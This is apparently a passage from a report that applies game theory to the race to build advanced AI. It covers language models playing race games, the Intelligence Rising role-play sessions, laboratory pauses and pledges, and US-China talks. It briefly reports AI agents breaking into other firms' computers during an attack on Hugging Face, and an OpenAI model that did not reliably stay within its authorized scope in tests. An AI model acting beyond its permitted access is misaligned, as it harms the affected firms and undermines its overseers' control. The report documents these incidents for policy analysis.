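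Instructions to the language models had a much larger effect than anything measured in people before they played. Pham and colleagues described each company's executive on a six-step scale from very cautious to very fond of risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An analyst who asks a language model to play a "hawkish" government may therefore learn mostly what the model associates with that word.

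Pham and colleagues also doubt that models always understand the game. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main comparison of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. Replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q could also change its choices, depending on which letter stood for which option. Larger models may do better, but the researchers did not run the same test on the seven.

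The experiments with more than two players used only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, in 180 races.

| Players in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% unsafe | 83.7% unsafe |
| 4 | 26.8% unsafe | 87.0% unsafe |
| 5 | 21.9% unsafe | 84.0% unsafe |

Neither language model became steadily less safe as the group grew, although some theoretical models suggest that larger races are less safe. The test is too weak to count against those theoretical models, because it ran only ten races for each combination of language model, risk level and group size. Adding players also changed the round payoffs and made the prompt longer.

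The races gave some support to the idea that falling behind encourages risk. With no description of its executive, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the executive was described as fond of risk, the order reversed, to 63 percent when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues think this is probably because unsafe choices put a player in the lead. The human results have the same problem. GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost the same in every position.

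These results are poor evidence about states and firms run by people. They would be more directly relevant if a company or government let AI agents choose its moves in a race, because the choice of model and the wording of its instructions could then affect the outcome more than the payoffs do.

### Role-play games between states and companies

Role-play games lack controlled payoffs but can include spying, elections, military threats and negotiation. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game *Intelligence Rising*, which its designers ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, divided into teams for the United States, China and two technology companies. Five sessions took place at conferences. Of the others, seven were for think tanks and other non-profit groups,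 seven for university courses and four for AI companies. At least 39 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

In each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and decides how to divide its research effort, without knowing what the others will do. Teams can keep some choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The game leads towards what its designers call radically transformative AI, which changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

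Few sessions produced an agreement to slow down or to develop this technology jointly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not give a number, so the rate of cooperation cannot be compared with the rate in the laboratory. When teams reached an agreement, the facilitator could ask each one privately whether it would comply. Cheating was easier if the teams had put little effort into verification. At least one team with a large research capacity usually cheated, which could lead to a cyberattack or military conflict in the closing minutes.

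The facilitators also asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team did, although many players knew the risks and discussed them during the game. Players who paused earlier, before reaching AI of general human ability, often avoided catastrophe, though the designers thought such caution might be less realistic.

Several conditions made agreements more likely or more durable:

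- Governments had enough control over their own companies to make them comply. This was easier for players representing China, while US companies often worked in secret behind their government's back.
- Players recognised the danger early and built trust over several turns. Negotiations that began near the end usually failed.
- The agreement included strong verification.
- The agreement protected each state's independence after one of them had built the most advanced AI.

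US elections could undo an agreement, especially when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Such changes shorten the horizon, which weakens cooperation in a repeated game. In many sessions, a team that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. In about a third of the most recent sessions, competition for chips led China to seize Taiwanese chip factories. Teams also stole AI models and research secrets in nearly every game. Theft could let a follower catch up suddenly and shorten the response window, but Gan's model leaves it out.

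Role-play is useful for finding moves like these that a model has left out, but much less useful for estimating how often they would happen. The three facilitators who reported the results had also designed the game and decided what happened in it. They had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions and otherwise relied mainly on memory. They set AI progress in the game to be faster than they expected in reality, which probably encouraged racing. Most players came from Europe or North America, so their portrayal of China's leaders is weak evidence about what those leaders would do.

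Players also know that a session ends after a few hours. A team that breaks a treaty in the last turn will face little or no punishment, as in a repeated game with a known final round, so some of the late cheating may come from the format. Real governments have no such final turn, unless they believe that the first advanced AI will decide everything.

The finding on protecting each state's independence has the clearest link to the payoffs of a cap. In Gan's example, a country that breaches alone takes all strategic control. If the other country instead kept 30 percent of it, the payoff for breaching alone (T) would fall from 3.2 to 2.24, below the 2.5 that each gets when both comply (R). The payoff for complying alone (S) would rise from 0.6 to 1.56, above the 1.0 from mutual racing. Complying would then be the best choice whatever the rival does. A guarantee of 20 percent would not be enough,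 because T would be 2.56, still slightly above R.

Such a guarantee would have to bind a country that had just become strong enough to ignore it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues illustrate this problem with China promising to let Western states build their own advanced AI later. They think the parties would need technical safeguards inside the AI systems themselves and inspectors to check that developers had installed them. That would require more cooperation on secret national security projects than states have managed before.

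## What companies and governments did between 2023 and 2026

By early December 2026, no group of companies or governments had adopted a mutual capability cap. Several had slowed down on their own, promised to do so, or called for joint limits. Their actions are better evidence of how they value the outcomes than any role-play game, because they face the consequences of what they do.

Public statements are the weakest part of this evidence, since a company that intends to race also gains if its call for restraint persuades others to slow down. A company's decision to slow down without its rivals is more informative. When P exceeds S, as in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, a company that expects its rivals to race does best to race too. If it slows down anyway, it may think its own system is so dangerous that S exceeds P, or it may expect rivals to follow. It may also gain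 something the payoffs leave out, such as time to repair a fault, protection from lawsuits or good publicity.

### Promises to stop, and the conditions attached

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because researchers could have learned little from models too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying such models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, R was hardly above P in 2023, since waiting would not have made later systems safer.

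In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to keep them safe. The commitment applied regardless of what rivals did, so keeping it would be in the company's interest only if pausing was its best choice even when rivals raced. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

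A company with a lead loses little by stopping until its rivals catch up. The new rule therefore fits a company for which P exceeds S, but it doesn't show whether that company is in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. A company in an assurance game would base its decision to pause on whether its rivals also paused, not on the size of its lead. Anthropic's sales had also grown enormously since 2023, which made any pause more expensive.

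Other laboratories tied their rules to what rivals do. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

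These clauses look like the matching response that can hold a cap together, but the companies never agreed on a common limit. They came closest at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 developers, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, promised not to build or release a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. Each company set its own threshold, so none could show that another had broken the agreement.

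Without a shared limit, the clauses let every company follow the least careful one. If a company has five rivals, each with an independent 10 percent chance per year of releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 41 percent. The clauses barely deter a careless rival, which loses little when others relax their rules unless it fears their systems. Each adjustment can then justify the next and gradually erode the limit.

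### The pauses of summer 2026

Most companies that paused in 2026 did so after accidents. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI gave details in its September post *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its measures in an August post on alignment and security. The Associated Press reported a wider pause at OpenAI in late September.

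| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks, reported on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | From late September until it was confident in additional safeguards |

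Anthropic also halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models. Reuters reported that in late September OpenAI shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

There is little public evidence that rivals exploited these pauses. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October, so its work continued while parts of OpenAI's stood still. But nobody can plan and train a new frontier model in two weeks, so anything rivals released during that time came from work already under way. Two weeks is also short compared with the seven weeks that the median model stays on top of the Epoch index. In August the technology writer Siegler, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the moment to a caution flag in motor racing. Racing rules require drivers to slow down together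 under a caution flag, whereas no agreement linked these pauses.

The pauses are therefore poor evidence about which game the rivals were playing. A company whose agents have broken into other firms' computers has reason to stop and repair its controls even if it has no competitors. It also faces lawsuits and official investigations if there is another break-in. These reasons would have applied in all three games.

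The pauses give some evidence of how quickly a company could carry out a threat to resume development. OpenAI stopped a large part of its training and restarted it within weeks, apparently without losing staff or equipment. A restart delay of one month shortens Gan's cap by about four months, and OpenAI's experience suggests that the delay after a short pause could be under a month. After a pause of a year or two, teams would have scattered and the delay could be much longer.

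### Calls to slow down together

AI company employees made the most prominent appeal for joint restraint, the "Pacing the Frontier" petition of 28 July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

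A company or employee who prefers joint restraint to a race has reason to want such tools in either game, since having the option has almost no downside. It is more revealing that the signatories appealed to a government, which can punish companies, and did not propose a deal among the companies. This suggests they doubted that such a deal would enforce itself.

Companies also have a legal reason not to make such a deal, since competitors who agree to limit their progress may break antitrust law. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support. The absence of a cap between companies is therefore weak evidence that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because the law might also prevent a cap in an assurance game.

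Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly helped to build their successors. The Hugging Face attack had also persuaded him that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He proposes three steps:

- Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether it follows its own safety rules, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models.
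- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed within days that OpenAI would do the same, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan.

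OpenAI's response follows the pattern of an assurance game, in which one party complies and the other then does the same. But OpenAI matched the other company only on inspection, and neither had yet accepted a limit on speed. Inspection could make a limit easier to sustain because it shortens the time a company's internal models stay hidden from its rivals, but a company could also accept inspectors and keep racing at full speed.

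Evaluators may have less access than the companies pledged. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but thinks neither laboratory is giving evaluators the full access of an employee, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. When evaluators can see less, a company gives up less by admitting them, so admitting them is weaker evidence that it intends to comply.

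Companies may also have matched each other's practices because they compete for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this effect a "Race to the Top". A practice that attracts good engineers is worthwhile whatever rivals do, so a company would adopt it in any of the three games. The effect should be strongest for practices that require little sacrifice, such as admitting inspectors. Delaying a model is a much larger sacrifice, and better recruitment is less likely to make up for it. Amodei also concedes that the effect is stronger for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

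### Does the leader want to freeze its lead?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he published his essay asking for a slowdown. The company had told investors it saw potential revenue of $30 trillion. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, other readers saw the essay as marketing ahead of the share sale.

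In the models, a leader's sincere fear of catastrophe and its self-interest often lead to the same choice. A cap that preserves the present order is worth more to the leader than to anyone else. In Gan's example, a country that expects 70 percent of strategic control would keep the cap if its rival did, while one left with 30 percent would break it. A leader can therefore want a cap for both reasons, and observers can't separate them by watching it call for one. A better test would be whether it accepted terms that let its rivals catch up.

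Zvi would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. A yes would mean that Amodei values stopping together highly and that the difficulty is trusting the others to stop. Amodei's November essay does not fully answer the question. In it, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because AI has benefits, and because he believes developers can build it safely. The first reason would no longer apply if those states paused too, but the other two would. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

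This position seems to conflict with one Anthropic took five months earlier. On 4 June, according to Axios, the company became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic wants governments to be able to pause but does not want them to do so yet.

ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied that the industry didn't need to slow down as a whole, and that he pointed to Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Each company would have enough reason to be careful on its own if a dangerous model harmed only the company that built it. His argument fails to the extent that a catastrophe would also hurt rivals and the public, since a company deciding alone ignores that part of the harm. Meta's competitive position may matter too, because a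 company that is behind has less to gain from a slowdown that keeps everyone in place, and Alberto thinks that only OpenAI and Anthropic now lead the field.

### What Anthropic gave up in November

In its most costly act of restraint, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the main and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety-related work.

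*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. No accident prompted the delay, which makes it better evidence about the game than the summer's pauses. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every US company paused for six weeks and Chinese laboratories kept their pace, the US would lose between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

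A leader that slows down without an agreement may hope that its rivals will do the same once they catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, that expectation makes slowing first worthwhile. Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as a demonstration of the principles he wants in law. That fits a leader trying to change what its rivals expect, and changing those expectations could move the parties from the bad equilibrium of an assurance game to the good one.

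The delay also has more ordinary explanations. Anthropic would want better security for its model weights even if it had no concern about a race, because they are its most valuable asset and could be stolen. A company that has already adopted strict rules loses less than its rivals if a legislature makes them compulsory. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, notes that the essay came as Anthropic was preparing for Democrats to take control of Congress in January 2027.

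The company also kept selling the better models it had released earlier in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, so customers would notice the delay only when the next generation arrived late. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares had begun trading that month, and they rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). The price should have fallen if investors had expected rivals to take the market during those six weeks. One morning of trading in a volatile first two weeks is weak evidence, but it suggests that the delay cost the company little, or that its reputation for caution was worth something.

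Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. This limits how the company uses a model, not how capable the model may be. The AI Futures Project's suggestion that companies automate research only with models perhaps nine months old is the same kind of limit. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

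Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and the offer to slowing to 85 when the driver should stop. Even if it took six more generations of models to reach the most dangerous level, the waiting periods would total only 84 days.

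How much a wait slows research depends on how often new models appear. Anthropic finished three models in roughly four months, or about one every 40 days. If that pace continued and each model advanced the frontier, the waits would have the following effects.

| Waiting period | Newer models that the company has but may not yet use for research |
|---|---|
| 14 days | One for about a third of the time, otherwise none |
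| 60 days | One or two |
| 90 days | Two or three |
| Nine months | Six or seven |

A 14-day wait keeps researchers close to the best model. Longer waits would keep them a fixed number of generations behind, which should slow the feedback from one model to the next, though the company would still move forward. A rival would gain little by breaking a 14-day rule, so that rule is easy to keep. It would gain much more by breaking a 90-day rule, so whether companies keep the short rule is a poor test of whether they would keep the long one.

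### Washington's refusal

Amodei's second and third steps need the US government, but President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he called fear of AI a "hoax" within 72 hours of the September essay and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He also said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

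Taken literally, these remarks describe a winner-take-all contest. In Roussel and colleagues' model, that means the winner's advantage W is at its maximum of 1. For a joint pause to be stable at that level, two equal states must see a catastrophe as twice as bad as they would need to at W = 0.7. But the remarks may not reveal what the administration believes. A government that expects to negotiate with China gains by appearing not to need a deal, like Fearon's states that hold out for better terms.

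The cost of slowing down may matter as much as the prize. Axios reported that about 40 percent of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one third of US wealth was in the same shares. In Gan's formulas, a fall in those shares would count toward d, the cost of pausing, which he sets at 0.2. If d were 1.0 instead, R would fall from 2.5 to 1.7, and the chance of timely detection needed to deter a breach would rise from 32 to 68 percent. If d were above 1.7, R would be lower than P, and the country would prefer a race even if it were certain its rival would comply. Trump's refusal fits a prisoner's dilemma with a very large prize, but it also fits a government that sees the prize as moderate and greatly fears a market crash.

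On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves, and the accord has no legal force. It does not limit capability or speed, so companies give up nothing in a race by signing it, and their signatures reveal little about their payoffs.

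Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such a law would solve the problem between US companies by giving them an outside enforcer, but it would leave the United States complying alone unless other countries took similar measures.

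### Beijing's suspicion

The Chinese press read Amodei's September essay as a plan to contain China. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, preserve US dominance and exclude China from global governance.

The reading has some support in what Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have written. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants any slowdown to leave the United States and its allies ahead of China. He supports limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures to stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of US models. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic says the main task is not to squander the existing advantage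 by making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

The New Indian Express calls the September essay a "Subversion document", using the term in Roussel and colleagues' model for a situation where the leader pauses and the laggard races. Amodei expects the laggard to keep racing and asks governments to deny it the means to do so. The column objects that, in the model, this situation ends when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as worse than it had thought, not when it has fewer chips.

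The model's formulas support the objection and add to it. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a laggard that is 0.2 behind joins a pause only if C, its loss from a catastrophe, is at least 3.6. If export controls widened the gap to 0.4, the threshold would rise to 4.1. A weaker laggard has less to lose from a risky attempt, so successful controls would make it less willing to join a pause.

Amodei's case for controls does not depend on China's consent, however. If the laggard can't catch up quickly, the leader can slow down alone without losing its position, and it keeps some protection if an agreement fails. Export controls thus make it easier for the United States to slow down alone, but they make a joint cap harder to reach. Which effect matters more depends on how long the slowdown needs to last. A lead of 6 to 12 months allows a short delay, but not the years that Plan A envisages.

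### The dialogue between the two governments

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September and agreed to talk regularly about AI. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments issued statements saying, in almost the same words, that they would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither statement mentions a limit on capability.

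On 10 November, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This extends an agreement Xi made with President Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi also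 agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. A capability cap would need a definition of superintelligence, but the same article reports that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition.

Both governments continued to compete throughout. Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the summit. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reported. Xi asked Washington there to work with Beijing on the dangers of AI and on keeping people in charge of it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*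 (2026). The models would predict this contrast between a leader and a laggard, since a laggard gains from common rules that also bind the leader. The contrast is equally consistent with two governments addressing different audiences, and China has not offered to limit its own laboratories.

The two governments' agreements so far need little enforcement. Reporting an accident to a rival helps prevent a crisis that would hurt both countries, and it requires giving up no capability. The rule on military decisions is harder to classify. A country might gain speed in battle by breaking it, and its rival would struggle to notice, so the rule may last only while both consider fully automated decisions too dangerous for themselves.

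Amodei's plan for China goes further, with four levels that rise from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Between them is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on the SALT treaties on US and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training its own successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions. It recalls that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which the parties could not reliably detect from a distance. Evaluators inside the laboratories could see what a data centre was doing, but a cap between the United States and China would require each to admit inspectors whom the other trusted, and neither has publicly offered to do so.
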